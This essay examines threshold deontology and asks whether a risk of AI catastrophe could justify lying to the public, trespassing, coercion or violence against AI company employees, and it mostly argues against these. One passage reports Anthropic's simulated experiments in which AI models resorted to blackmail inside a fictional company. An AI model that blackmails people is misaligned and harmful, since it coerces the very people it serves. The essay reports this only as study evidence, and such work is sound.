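# Threshold Deontology and AI Catastrophe: When Stakes Could Override Moral Constraints

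## What moral constraints are, and three views of when they give way

Some people believe that artificial intelligence (AI) may kill everyone on Earth. May someone who believes this lie to the public, trespass at an AI company's offices, or injure someone who works there, if doing so would reduce the danger? Many people think such acts are wrong even when they would do some good, but many of them would also balk at letting humanity die out to avoid telling one lie. Threshold deontology is a position in moral philosophy that accommodates both judgements. Deontology is the family of theories on which an act can be wrong because of the kind of act it is, even when it would have the best results. Threshold deontologists add that these prohibitions give way when the threatened harm exceeds some level.

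### Constraints and goals

Philosophers often introduce these prohibitions with a case in which a surgeon has five patients dying of organ failure and a sixth, healthy patient whose organs would save all five. By stipulation, killing the sixth patient would have no other consequences that matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* describes this killing as universally condemned, although it would leave four more people alive than doing nothing.

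The ban on killing the healthy patient is a side constraint, a moral limit on what one may do to others that holds even when violating it would bring about more good. The term comes from the American philosopher Robert Nozick's 1974 book *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. A surgeon whose goal is to save lives has a reason to operate. The constraint restricts the means she may use to pursue any goal, rather than being another goal to weigh against saving lives.

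Counting a killing as an especially bad result is not enough to explain the verdict, because that explanation fails when there are killings on both sides. Judith Jarvis Thomson, in *Some Ruminations on Rights* (1977), imagines a villain who will kill five people unless you kill a man named Charles. If the aim were to have as few killings as possible, you should kill Charles, but Thomson thinks it plain that you may not. Portmore's general definition, in *Consequentializing Constraints* (2021), is that a moral view contains a constraint against a type of act if it prohibits the act even when doing it once would stop two or more other people from each doing something morally comparable. So someone convinced that a reckless company will kill thousands cannot defend killing an employee merely on the grounds that there would be fewer killings overall.

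Nozick believes in side constraints because people live separate lives. A patient who puts up with a painful operation to avoid worse pain later is the one who benefits from it. When the surgeon kills one patient to save five others, the one who dies gets nothing in return, and there is no larger being called society that benefits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* objects that this argument is too quick. A utilitarian, who wants the greatest total welfare, can reject the idea of such a being and still believe that less harm is better than more, whoever suffers it. This leaves what philosophers call the paradox of deontology, the puzzle of why, if killings are so terrible, it is wrong to commit one that would prevent five. Deontologists have offered several replies but agree on none, and the puzzle is no easier to solve when one killing would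 prevent five million.

### Consequentialism, absolutism and threshold deontology

Consequentialism is the view that the rightness of an act depends only on its outcomes. Its best-known adherents are utilitarians in the tradition of Jeremy Bentham. For a consequentialist who judges each act separately, the ban on killing or lying is a rule of thumb. It is useful because such acts usually end badly, but it has no force when breaking it would clearly do more good.

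Few philosophers seem willing to apply this without reservation. PhilPeople's *Survey Results* for the 2020 PhilPapers survey of philosophers put consequentialism at 31%, deontology at 32% and virtue ethics, which starts from good character, at 37%. Respondents could choose more than one. Yet only 22% would push a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five people, a case that trades one life for five, as the surgeon's does. Some of those who lean towards consequentialism must therefore not have endorsed the push.

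Consequentialists can consistently accept moral constraints if they judge rules, rather than single acts, by their results. In *What Deontological Bars?* (2026), an essay about disputes inside the AI safety movement, the blogger Scott Alexander calls such people "constraint consequentialists". They try to improve the world but will not break certain hard rules to do it. Alexander's example is the assassination of a bad elected leader, and he gives two reasons against it. First, the would-be assassin may be wrong about the results, expecting a better successor and getting chaos or a police state. Second, even if she is a gifted forecaster, far more people believe they are gifted forecasters than are, so the rule can hold steady only if everyone keeps it, including the gifted.

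This position appeals to people who care about outcomes and distrust fanatics, but it has well-known problems. If breaking the rule really would have better results this time, keeping it looks like superstition. If keeping the rule always has better results, the rule adds nothing to the aim of getting the best results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that such a theory cannot easily explain why the victim of a broken rule has a personal complaint, rather than the world in general having gone slightly worse. The charge of superstition matters most for AI. If keeping a rule would in fact let everyone die, a consequentialist has little defense of keeping it except that people who believe they are in that situation are nearly always mistaken. That may be a very good reason, but it depends on the evidence and could in principle stop applying.

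Absolutism is the view that at least some constraints may never be crossed, whatever is at stake. Its classic representative is Immanuel Kant, who endorsed the saying "do justice though the world perish." In the twentieth century, Elizabeth Anscombe held that a truly moral person would not even consider a forbidden act as a way to avert disaster. Absolutists accept that keeping a constraint can have tragic results, but they hold that allowing the tragedy is still the right thing to do. For someone who expects AI to cause human extinction, Kant's saying describes a literal choice. An absolutist need not treat every constraint this way. She may hold that killing an innocent person is never permissible but that lying sometimes is.

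Threshold deontology, also called moderate deontology, falls between these two views, and the legal philosopher Michael Moore is a prominent defender. The threshold is the amount of harm averted at which a given constraint stops forbidding an act. Saving five people falls below it, so the surgeon may not kill one to save them, even though the result would be better. Once the threshold is passed, consequences determine whether an act is right. Larry Alexander, a leading critic, describes the forbidden act in *Deontology at the Threshold* (2000) as becoming, on this view, "permissible or mandatory" once enough lives are at risk. If large enough stakes could make a normally forbidden act mandatory, then a person persuaded of the danger from AI might have a duty to act, not just permission.

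Defenders of thresholds differ over their form. In the simple version, all constraints lapse at one fixed level of disaster. In the sliding-scale version, the level rises with the seriousness of the wrong. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, it takes less to justify stepping on a snail than stepping on a baby. The threshold can also be part of the constraint itself. In Portmore's illustration, nobody may murder one person except to save at least 1,000 lives, and nobody may take a chance *n* of murdering someone except to save at least *n* × 1,000 lives. A 50% risk of killing a bystander would then require saving at least 500 lives. The figures are invented, and critics object that any figure would be arbitrary. Most threshold deontologists set the level so high that they disagree with absolutists only about catastrophes, and so agree with them about nearly every case that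 actually arises.

In a footnote, Nozick left open whether side constraints are absolute or "may be violated in order to avoid catastrophic moral horror", a question he hoped "largely to avoid". Thomson found the evasion unsettling. To her, much of Nozick's book, including its attack on redistributive taxation, seems to need rights that never yield, while other passages allow that they sometimes do. But the footnote also shows that Nozick thought it would take a catastrophe to put the absoluteness of constraints in doubt. His arguments had already settled that constraints do not yield to a somewhat better outcome.

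A few philosophers would reject the choice between absolutism and a threshold. Bernard Williams thought that some situations are so monstrous that moral reasoning cannot guide us, and we simply act. His view is little help to someone deciding in advance what she may do about AI, because she has time to think and wants reasons.

### Liability and lesser evil

Some defences of violence do not appeal to a threshold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) distinguishes two kinds of justification for harming someone, and the distinction applies to arguments about attacks on AI companies or the people who work at them.

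Suppose a man is trying to murder someone out of jealousy, and his victim can survive only by throwing a grenade at him. Killing the attacker would save one life and end another, so the number of lives saved doesn't justify it. Almost everyone except strict pacifists still thinks the victim may throw the grenade. The attacker has forfeited his right not to be killed or, on another account, never had such a right in these circumstances. He has no grounds for complaint and no claim to compensation, and he may not fight back. The victim has a liability justification, which is a case for harming someone because that person has forfeited the right not to be harmed, for example by attacking others.

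Now suppose a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and an engineer can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill a workman. The workman has threatened nobody and keeps his right not to be killed. If diverting the trolley is still permissible, it is because of a lesser-evil justification, which permits harming someone who keeps that right when doing so averts far greater harm. The workman's right persists even when the engineer overrides it, which explains why a slight gain would not be enough and why many people think that victims of such harms deserve compensation. Some philosophers even hold that these victims may use force to resist. Only a lesser-evil justification needs a threshold, because only in that case does a right remain that the good achieved must outweigh.

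Most people think that saving five lives justifies killing one in the trolley case (63% of the philosophers in the PhilPapers survey would turn the trolley) but not in the surgeon case. A common explanation is that the surgeon uses the patient's body to save the others, whereas turning the trolley would save the five even if the workman were not on the other track. How far the benefit must outweigh the harm therefore depends on how the harm comes about as well as on its size. Someone who hurts an engineer to frighten an industry is using that engineer, so the act is more like the surgeon's than like turning the trolley.

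Such an attacker could claim instead that AI developers are liable, but she would have to show that they pose an unjust threat and bear the right kind of responsibility for it. Philosophers disagree about what kind that is. On one account, only blameworthy people are liable, which would exclude a developer who reasonably believes that her work is safe. On a broader account, moral responsibility for the threat is enough, which means being of sound mind, in control, and aware that what one is doing is dangerous. Jeff McMahan, who defends the broader account, extends it even to a careful driver whose car goes out of control, because she knew that driving carries risks. Many find it too harsh to hold such a driver liable.

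Anyone tempted to rely on the broader account should worry that it can make her liable to defensive force if she is mistaken, even if she is blameless. In McMahan's example, a homeowner has heard that a murderer has escaped from prison. When the murderer's innocent twin rings her doorbell to ask for a telephone, she aims a shotgun at him. Her evidence is good but she is wrong, and defenders of the account hold that she is now the one liable to defensive force. By the same reasoning, a person who attacks a developer on a mistaken theory of AI risk is herself the unjust threat. Liability also does not spread to guards, neighbours or families. In the grenade case, the threat is immediate, its source is certain, and the grenade will end it. None of these conditions holds when someone injures one employee of one company.

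### Why lying, lawbreaking, coercion and violence may differ

Anyone who thinks that catastrophe can override moral constraints must still ask which constraints it can override and how high the stakes must be. In Thomson's example, a child will die without a drug, and the only supply is yours, in a locked box on your back porch, while you are out of town. Thomson holds that we may break into the box. She says this would *infringe* your property rights but not *violate* them, because a violation is an infringement that is also wrong. Afterwards we must at least offer to pay for the damage, which shows that you had the rights all along. But we could not kill you to save the child. Saving one child's life is enough to override your right over the box, but not your right to live.

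Part of the reason is that some harms can be compensated more fully than others. An owner can replace a broken lock. In one chapter of his book, Nozick allows some crossings of a person's rights without consent if the victim is fully compensated, but the dead cannot be compensated. Property damage and a night's trespass are largely repairable, while killing and maiming are the least repairable. This favours a sliding scale over a single level at which every prohibition gives way.

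Lying fits less neatly. A lie need not affect anyone's body or property, which suggests a low threshold. But a person who lies about AI risk deprives her listeners of the means to judge the danger for themselves, and money cannot compensate them for that. *What Deontological Bars?* considers whether a blogger may spread mild misinformation for a good cause when others already do so. Alexander concludes that the blogger may not. He then asks how badly honest writers would have to be losing for the answer to change, and doubts that such a point exists. It seems that even someone who defends rules on consequentialist grounds can end up looking for a threshold.

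Lawbreaking and coercion each include both minor and serious acts. The law forbids both murder and staying on a company's lawn after the owner has asked one to leave, so the threshold for breaking it depends mostly on what else the act involves. Coercion, the use of force or threats to override someone's choice, includes both blocking a gate for an hour and locking a person up for a year. Even violence can be mild. Thomson thinks we may pinch a person without consent to spare a single cow from severe pain. The thresholds depend more on the particular act, its victims and the damage it does than on which of the four categories it falls under. A person can consistently think that the danger from AI would justify a break-in but not come close to justifying a beating.

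## The lie to the murderer at the door, and lying to warn about AI

A murderer knocks and asks whether your friend, who has just run inside to hide, is in the house. You cannot avoid answering yes or no. Most people think you should say no, and many would blame you for saying anything else. Immanuel Kant held that you must not lie even in this case. The lie would save an innocent life and do almost no harm to anyone who could fairly object, so if stakes can ever override a constraint, they should override the constraint against lying here.

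### Constant's challenge and Kant's answer

The case comes from Benjamin Constant, a French politician and writer. In a 1796 pamphlet, he wrote that an unconditional duty to tell the truth would make society impossible, and he cited a "German philosopher" who thought it a crime to lie to the murderer at the door. According to the introduction to Kant's *On a supposed right to lie from philanthropy* in the Cambridge edition, the pamphlet's German editor added a note that Constant had told him he meant Kant. *Bidding Farewell to Kant's Murderer at the Door* (2025), from Cambridge University Press, calls the attribution unwarranted, because Kant had never defended an absolute duty of truthfulness in print. Kant then defended the view instead of disowning it.

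Constant's solution was that a duty exists only where someone has a corresponding right. You owe the truth only to someone who has a right to it, and nobody has a right to a truth that injures others.

Kant, in *On a Supposed Right to Tell Lies from Benevolent Motives* (1797), replied that a "right to the truth" makes no sense, since truth is not a possession that we can grant to one person and refuse to another. He conceded that the lie does not wrong the murderer, who has no business forcing the question. But he held that it wrongs mankind in general, because every lie helps to make people's statements less credible, and contracts depend on credible statements. One lie to one killer will hardly damage the practice of making contracts, but Kant objects mainly to the principle the liar acts on. He thinks a duty of truthfulness that allows exceptions is no longer a duty that anyone can rely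 on.

Kant also argues from responsibility. Suppose you say that your friend is out and, without your knowing it, he has slipped out. The murderer leaves, meets him in the street and kills him. Kant says that a court could justly hold you responsible for the death, because if you had told the truth, the neighbours might have caught the murderer while he searched the house. If you tell the truth and your friend dies, Kant thinks you have harmed him but not wronged him, and his death is an accident, because you were not free to say anything else. On this view, only the liar is responsible for what follows, even if he could not have foreseen it. But the argument assumes what Kant needs to prove, because you are not free to lie only if lying is already forbidden.

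### How Korsgaard and Ross permit the lie

The American philosopher Christine Korsgaard, in *The Right to Lie* (1986), tries to show that Kant's own principles permit the lie. One version of his basic moral principle, the Formula of Universal Law, requires us to act only in ways that everyone in our position could. Most lies fail this test because they deceive people only as long as most speakers are honest. Korsgaard argues that the lie to the murderer passes. A murderer who gets his information by asking householders must be hiding that he is one, so he thinks you don't know who you are talking to. He would therefore believe you even if everybody lied to murderers. The philosopher Alexander Pruss argues instead, in *Kantian Maxims and Lying*, that this formula does commit Kant to the ban.

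Another version, the Formula of Humanity, forbids treating people merely as means, and Korsgaard thinks it rules out every lie. Nobody can consent to a lie, because it works only if the hearer doesn't know about it, so the liar operates the other person's reason like a machine. But Korsgaard treats this formula as an ideal for people who deal honestly with one another. She thinks you may depart from it when following it would make you a tool of evil, though you may never break the Formula of Universal Law. In his lectures, Kant called a lie told to someone who is abusing your honesty "a weapon of defense". Korsgaard adds that you ought to lie to the murderer, both to help your friend and out of self-respect.

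Her permission to lie resembles a liability justification because it rests on the murderer's deceit rather than on how many people the lie would save. It does not allow us to deceive people merely because we think their purposes are bad. She is sceptical of thresholds because the common-sense rule that we may depart from ordinary norms when the results would be "very bad" leaves open how bad they must be and why slightly bad results are not enough.

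W. D. Ross, a British philosopher of the early twentieth century, gave a simpler answer. He was an intuitionist, and Korsgaard's *What's Wrong With Lying?* describes intuitionists as thinking that lying is wrong just because it is lying. In *The Right and the Good* (1930), Ross listed several basic duties, including keeping promises, not injuring others and helping them. He called these prima facie duties, meaning that each one settles what we should do unless a weightier duty opposes it. He thought we have a duty not to lie because we implicitly promise to be truthful when we enter a conversation. The duty to protect your friend from the murderer at the door easily outweighs this one.

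Ross thought that if keeping a promise would produce 1,000 units of good and breaking it 1,001, we should keep it, and that only a much greater difference could justify breaking it. This is close to threshold deontology, although Ross thought there was no formula for weighing a promise against the good that breaking it would do. He also thought that someone who breaks a promise for good reason should still feel some compunction and owes the other person something afterwards.

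### The case for never crossing the line

Absolutists think Ross is wrong to weigh duties at all. In "Modern Moral Philosophy" (1958), the essay that gave consequentialism its name, Elizabeth Anscombe discussed people who think it an open question whether to have an innocent man executed if enough depends on it. She wrote that she did not want to argue with them because they showed a corrupt mind. There is a practical case for refusing to treat the question as open. A person who will do anything to avert something worse can be controlled by anyone who can threaten something worse or persuade her that it is coming.

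Anscombe's view of responsibility is close to Kant's. She holds that we are responsible for the bad results of our bad acts, get no credit for their good results, and are not responsible for the bad results of our good acts. So if you refuse to lie and the murderer kills your friend, only the murderer is responsible for the death.

The legal philosopher John Finnis denies that the weighing is possible. In *Natural Law and Natural Rights* (1980) he argues that life, knowledge, friendship and a few other goods are basic and cannot be measured on a common scale. The claim that an act which destroys one person's life does more good overall is therefore meaningless rather than false, and it cannot justify anything. On his view, we may sometimes accept damage to a basic good as a side effect but may never choose it. Following Thomas Aquinas, he holds that lying is always wrong. In 1987 he, Joseph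 Boyle and Germain Grisez applied the same reasoning to nuclear deterrence. They concluded that the West had to give it up, even unilaterally and at the risk of Soviet domination, because it depended on a willingness to kill millions of civilians.

Absolute prohibitions are attractive partly because nobody ever has to break one. Duties to rescue can conflict, but a person can always refrain from both lying and killing, if only by staying silent and doing nothing.

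The problem with this view is that the number of deaths never matters. If you are not responsible for one murder because somebody else commits it, you would not be responsible for a thousand, or for the murder of everyone. Finnis's argument doesn't take numbers into account either. Korsgaard finds it grotesque for the householder to say that she has done her part and the rest is not her responsibility. Kant could accept this, she explains, because he thought morality gives us grounds to hope for a God who makes right action turn out well in the end. Anscombe and Finnis, as Catholics, had a similar hope. Without it, few people can accept absolutism about lying when everyone's life is at stake. Absolutism about killing the innocent is easier to believe, but it faces the same objection.

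### Why the public is not the murderer

Most people who believe in thresholds set a low one for lying, and saving one life is usually enough to meet it. A false belief seldom does lasting damage, and the liar can often correct it the next day. Kant disagreed. As Korsgaard reads him, he thought lying was worse in itself than coercion because it interferes more directly with a person's reason. She notes that Cardinal Newman, too, would rather knock the murderer down and call the police than lie to him. Few people share that ranking, but Kant's objection to lying is much more plausible when the listener isn't a murderer.

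Korsgaard's permission to lie does not cover an advocate who exaggerates the danger from AI to win votes for a law, because the voters have neither threatened nor deceived anyone. The advocate also needs the voters' help, whereas the householder only needs the murderer to go away. For Korsgaard, if you need someone's contribution to your aim, you must put the facts before her and ask. The householder knows that her friend is inside and what the murderer wants, but the advocate is relying on an estimate that could be badly wrong. Telling the voters honestly what the estimate is based on gives them a chance to find any mistake. By Kant's standard, the advocate would also be responsible for whatever the exaggeration caused, including violence by a frightened follower.

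Kant's worry about credibility is weak in the case of the murderer at the door, but it is serious for warnings about AI. A movement that lies whenever it thinks the stakes are high enough gives people reason to ignore its true warnings too. Many people already suspect that the warnings are made in bad faith. Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that talk of extinction can advertise how powerful the technology is. Scott Alexander, in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), answers that independent experts are just as worried as company ones, and that the company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. That defence works only while the warnings are sincere, and one proven exaggeration would badly damage it.

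So the threshold for lying to the public should be far higher than for lying to the murderer. It could still be finite, but no advocate has ever been in a position where lying was certain to save humanity.

### Hiding how worried one is

Critics accuse people who fear AI of understating the danger as well as hyping it. Leahy and Alfour (2023), in *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, attacked an argument they had heard from many people in AI safety. The argument was that stopping progress towards artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at nearly all mental work) would be best but is not feasible, and that anyone who demands it will look extreme and lose influence over smaller measures. Its proponents concluded that it is better to be tactical and avoid only outright falsehoods.

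The essay's main example was support for responsible scaling policies, under which companies keep building stronger models but promise precautions as the danger grows. Leahy and Alfour believed that many supporters privately thought a saner world would already have stopped. Because those supporters praised the policies much more loudly than they voiced that belief, outsiders concluded that most experts found it acceptable to continue. Leahy and Alfour counted hiding a belief in a way that predictably misleads people as lying, whatever the intention. They said people should be honest even if honesty seemed to raise the chance of doom.

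Most of their reasons concern results, even though the position sounds like Kant's. They argue that lies hurt potential allies, that junior people copy their leaders, and that open agreement would make a halt easier to organise. They call not lying in public about grave matters "a very strong baseline" and say that departing from it takes a much better reason than one's own influence, which leaves room for a threshold.

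Some of the replies disputed the facts. Paul Christiano, whom Leahy and Alfour had singled out for his silence, said he had never hidden his view that slower development would be safer. Ryan Greenblatt, another safety researcher, thought that well-implemented scaling policies required by a regulator could cut the risk below 5%, and someone who believes that can sincerely prefer such policies. Other critics objected to the word "lying". One compared the tactic to wanting a minimum wage of $20 an hour but campaigning for $15 because the lower figure might pass, which is honest unless the campaigner denies wanting $20. Daniel Filan observed that if he took iron supplements and never mentioned it, people would wrongly assume that he didn't, but nobody would call him a liar.

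Some silences do mislead, though the critics are right that the definition is too broad. Suppose an advocate thinks there is a 20% chance that AI will kill everyone. If she tells a reporter 80%, or 1%, she is lying. If she testifies about laboratory security and discusses only engineered viruses, her selectiveness is acceptable as long as she gives her real view to anyone who asks. It is worse if she picks true statements about viruses so that an official will leave the meeting believing she has no larger fear, because she has then deceived him. On Korsgaard's reading, Kant would condemn even a slight change of emphasis made to ensure a reaction. Hardly any advocacy could meet that standard, since a ten-minute briefing has to leave out nearly everything. A more workable test is whether the emphasis leads the listener towards the speaker's own main reasons or away from them.

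The same test applies to vivid evidence. In experiments that Anthropic published in 2025, AI models resorted to blackmail in a fictional company. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* stated that the experiments were controlled simulations and that the company had seen no such behaviour in real use. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team, who said that the point was to have results "visceral enough to land with people". Choosing a striking result is fair emphasis, but describing it to a minister without mentioning the simulation would be exaggeration.

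### Candour or tact

In 2025 Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued that candour also works better. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, he describes a dinner at which his companions mentioned only the risk that AI might help Iran with nuclear material. An elected official there replied that he was far more worried about superintelligence wiping everyone out, perhaps starting within three years.

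Soares also blames timidity for the reception of SB 1047, a California bill that more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. The governor vetoed it in 2024. One of its drafters thought it had been slightly too controversial. Soares thinks politicians took it for ordinary regulation of a new industry, because people who expected everyone to die would be unlikely to ask only for annual reports. In the discussion of *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, a critic answered that a stronger bill would have lost votes, and that Washington had become more receptive mainly because AI had improved. Soares agreed that he might have expected a blunter bill to be less likely to pass, but thought it would have improved the public conversation. His best evidence is that five of the seven national security professionals he approached praised his book on extinction. This shows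 that some serious people will listen to blunt warnings, but it is little evidence of whether legislatures will act on them.

One can argue for tact without endorsing deception. Dario Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), blames a political backlash partly on sensational voices who demanded extreme measures without the evidence to justify them, and he asks for sober, pragmatic discussion. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote in reply to Leahy and Alfour that he would press a button to stop progress towards general AI for 50 years, but that he did not want researchers to campaign for a generic pause. He argued that climate scientists helped their cause by saying the danger was real, but that pressure on them to endorse shrinking the economy had hurt it. Hubinger's position is both tactful and honest, because he states his fear as well as his doubts about the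 remedy. Amodei's advice is honest too if "sober" describes the tone and the evidence, but not if it means quoting a lower risk than one believes in.

Newer evidence suggests that advocates have overestimated how much candour would hurt their cause. In *The Spectre Haunting the AI Safety Community* (2026), Alfour reports that the campaign group ControlAI briefed more than 150 British lawmakers on extinction risk, and that 112 backed its campaign. A critic counted only 35 of the 650 members of the House of Commons among the backers, and found little sign that AI takeover was a priority for any of them. Signing a statement commits a lawmaker to little, so the result shows that lawmakers will hear the argument, not that they will legislate. Another critic accused ControlAI of exaggerating the harm from deepfakes in an earlier campaign, probably to slow AI down. Alfour denied that the campaign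 was misleading.

The head of CeSIA, a French think tank, describes a case of understatement in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026). Around ten organisations, most of which had signed a public call for limits on dangerous AI, drafted a joint submission to an international consultation. They feared that officials who disagreed about any particular danger would stop reading, so the draft referred to "unacceptable risks" without naming any. CeSIA hesitated for two weeks, then declined to sign and sent its own submission naming the risks. Its head still thinks bluntness can be a mistake in a first meeting with a policymaker, for instance when a useful measure does not depend on understanding catastrophic risk. Avoiding bluntness is reasonable in a conversation like that, but harder to defend in a document meant to tell governments which risks are unacceptable.

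## Torture and the ticking bomb: where a threshold could lie

Police learn that a bomb will go off at noon in a crowded building, and that they can find it in time only by torturing someone. Few constraints are as strict as the one against torture, so if enough lives can override it, they can probably override the constraints against lying and trespass too. Threshold deontologists also face the question of how many lives would be enough.

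Real interrogations led Michael Moore to take up the question in *Torture and the Balance of Evils* (1989). The Landau Commission, an Israeli inquiry, had examined how the country's General Security Service questioned terrorist suspects and found its methods "largely to be defended, both morally and legally". Moore holds that no one may torture an innocent person to save two or three others. He sets the threshold so high that almost none of the decisions a real interrogator faces, and perhaps none at all, would reach it. He compares a constraint to a dam, an image he credits to the philosopher Joseph Raz. The water can rise a long way with no effect, but it spills over once it reaches the top.

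In the usual ticking-bomb case, the police are holding the man who planted the bomb. Because he created the danger, his liability might justify torturing him without any appeal to a threshold. According to a review of Uwe Steinhoff's *On the Ethics of Torture* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Steinhoff calls himself a threshold deontologist but defends torture only in narrow circumstances, in particular some cases of self-defence, and does not rest that defence on consequences. Moore also considers a terrorist's wife who refuses to tell the police what she knows. If she has no good reason for her silence, she may be open to harsh treatment, but a death threat from her husband's organisation would be a good reason.

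The ticking bomb case tests a threshold only if the torture victim has done nothing wrong, such as the bomber's innocent mother. The torture could then be justified only as the lesser evil. The case also assumes that the bomb exists and that torture will work, which real interrogators seldom know.

### The threshold as a formula

Call the harm that an act does to innocent people *h*, and the harm that it averts *H*. Threshold deontologists hold that the act is permissible only if *H* reaches or exceeds *T*(*h*), the threshold for doing that much harm:

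*H* ≥ *T*(*h*)

For a consequentialist who judges each act separately, *T*(*h*) equals *h*, because the act only has to avert as much harm as it causes. For an absolutist about torture, *T*(*h*) is infinite.

Suppose the threshold for torturing one innocent person is 1,000 lives. A bomb is about to kill 999 people, and the bomber will reveal where it is if the police torture his innocent mother. The police may not torture her, so the 999 people die. If one more visitor had walked into the building, the police would have been permitted to torture her, and all 1,000 people would have lived.

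In the simple version of the view, *T*(*h*) is a fixed amount, *K*. On a sliding scale, it can be a multiple of the harm done, *m* × *h*, or the sum of the two, *K* + *m* × *h*. With invented figures, and with *h* counted in people tortured, these rules require the following numbers of lives:

| People tortured | Fixed: 1,000 | Multiple: 1,000 × *h* | Sum: 500 + 500 × *h* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
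| 2 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,500 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 5,500 |

The fixed rule has two odd results. Once 1,000 lives are at risk, it lets the police torture ten people as readily as one. And if the same level covers every constraint, you may not lie to the murderer at the door, because only one friend is hiding in your house. The multiple avoids both, but it makes the threshold depend entirely on how much harm the act does. A lie that harms nobody would have a threshold of zero, so the slightest benefit would justify it. The sum keeps a constraint against harmless lies, because *K* can stand for the kind of wrong and *m* × *h* for its size.

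In *Law, Economics, and Morality*, the legal scholars Zamir and Medina (2010) propose using mathematical threshold functions to decide whether any act or rule that infringes a constraint is permissible. They want to keep the precision of economic analysis of law but correct its neglect of constraints. They think moderate deontology, in turn, arguably lacks precision. Anyone who writes such a formula must state how the threshold grows and what counts towards it. But the formula doesn't determine the numbers, so two people who accept the same one could still disagree about whether *K* is 5 or 5,000.

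They could also disagree about what belongs in *H*. Moore thinks that averting horrors does more to justify a wrong than making people very well off. Samantha Brennan, a philosopher who has tried to work out how thresholds are built, goes further. She thinks each person who benefits must have at least some minimum at stake, so preventing minor headaches, however many, could not count towards justifying a murder. She also thinks at least one of these people must stand to lose as much as the victim.

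Cook (2017), in *Three Worries about Moderate Deontology*, objects to Brennan's view. Suppose a million people will each lose a thumb unless you remove one person's arm. On Brennan's view you may not do it, because nobody in the million stands to lose as much as an arm. But if one more person who would lose an arm joins them, the million thumbs suddenly count. Cook concludes that every harm, even a headache, counts for something. That avoids the sudden jump but leaves open whether enough headaches could justify torture. Cook doubts that they could but doesn't explain why.

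### Why any number looks arbitrary

Larry Alexander thinks that any threshold for torture would be arbitrary, whether it was 900, 1,000 or 2,000 lives, and that deontologists adopted thresholds only to escape embarrassing examples.

Ellis (1992), in *Deontology and the Arbitrary*, illustrates the problem with a series of murders. Terrorists have hijacked a plane and will blow it up unless you murder someone. Act 1 is murdering one person to save one, Act 2 is murdering one to save two, and so on up to Act 400. A threshold deontologist thinks Act 1 is wrong and, Ellis supposes, Act 400 is right. Somewhere in between, the acts change from wrong to right. Yet nobody can say why the change should come at Act 27 rather than Act 28, and deontologists do not believe the difference between right and wrong is arbitrary.

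Ellis traces the difficulty to the lack of a common scale. For a deontologist, murder is wrong in itself, whereas saving lives matters as a goal. Speed limits do not raise this problem, because their purpose is to protect life. A driver who speeds along empty roads with a heart-attack patient can compare the danger she creates with the danger she reduces. People may disagree about whether she went too fast, but they know what sort of facts would help settle it.

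Some deontologists reply that a wise person can judge such matters without a formula. Ellis dismisses this as bluff, because judgement needs a basis and the wise person has no more idea than anyone else how to weigh a murder against 27 deaths. He also does not think there could be an exact threshold that we have failed to discover, because we already know everything relevant about Act 27.

The most popular reply is that the boundary is vague. If you take grains from a heap of sand one at a time, no single grain makes the difference between a heap and not a heap, but eventually there is plainly no heap left. The word "heap" is still useful because there are many clear cases on either side. In the same way, murdering one person to save one could be clearly wrong and murdering one to save a million clearly right, with no exact point where the change occurs.

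Ellis grants that wrongness may fade gradually, but he denies that this helps, because a vague boundary still has to be somewhere. Placing the change roughly between 50 and 60 lives is as arbitrary as placing it at 57, and someone else could just as well place it between 7 and 20. People's agreement about which things are red and which are orange settles roughly where the boundary between those colours lies. Ellis thinks that agreement cannot settle a moral question in this way, because a person must be able to ask whether her whole society is wrong. Some defenders of thresholds do not want a gradual change. Nozick wrote that he had not imagined the transition as smooth, and Thomas Nagel suggested 50 lives as a possible threshold for killing an innocent person.

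Vagueness therefore explains why nobody can name an exact number, but not why the number should be in the hundreds rather than the millions. It would be a mistake to become an absolutist for this reason, though, because absolutists have a similar problem, as Ellis points out in a footnote. They think you may kill an attacker to save your own life, but not to stop him standing on your gouty foot. There are many injuries of increasing severity between these two, and it is hard to see how an absolutist could say, without weighing consequences, which of them are bad enough to justify killing.

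*The Rationality of Threshold Deontology* (2018), a chapter in a collection on Larry Alexander's work edited by Heidi Hurd, argues that thresholds are part of deontology rather than an addition to it. On its account, the duty not to torture overrides the duty to save lives below the threshold because it is more stringent. The duty to save lives becomes more stringent as more people are in danger, and above the threshold it is the more stringent of the two. A deontologist who explains in this way why constraints usually hold therefore needs no separate principle to explain why they sometimes give way.

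This is a good answer to the charge that thresholds are an afterthought, but it can help us locate the threshold only if we can measure stringency without first asking which duty overrides the other. One possible measure is punishment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, citing work by Hurd and Moore, observes that we rightly punish some breaches of duty more severely than others, which suggests that duties differ in stringency. But many legal systems do not punish strangers for failing to rescue people at all, so we could learn little from punishments about the strength of a duty to save 1,000 lives.

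Cook answers Ellis by proposing that researchers survey the public on many invented cases and average the answers. Threshold deontology is meant to capture common moral judgement, he argues, so using that judgement to find the thresholds is not arbitrary. He expects two boundaries for each constraint instead of one. In his illustration, murdering one person is wrong if it saves fewer than 50, permissible but not required if it saves between 50 and 100, and a duty if it saves more than 100. The middle range covers cases where people feel torn and would not blame someone for either choice.

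The range is an improvement because it separates when a person may do something terrible from when she must. The averaging is less convincing. Larry Alexander has said that even if almost everyone's intuition favoured a threshold of 56, he would want a deeper explanation of why that intuition should decide the matter. Cook replies that a theory of common sense needs no deeper explanation. But a woman the police are about to torture could fairly ask for one, and the average result of a survey would not provide it. Cook also excludes the answers of absolutists and consequentialists as contrary to common sense, which removes many of the people who disagree. And he lets each culture set its own thresholds, so the threshold might have been very low in imperial China, one of the places Moore's notes cite for legalised torture.

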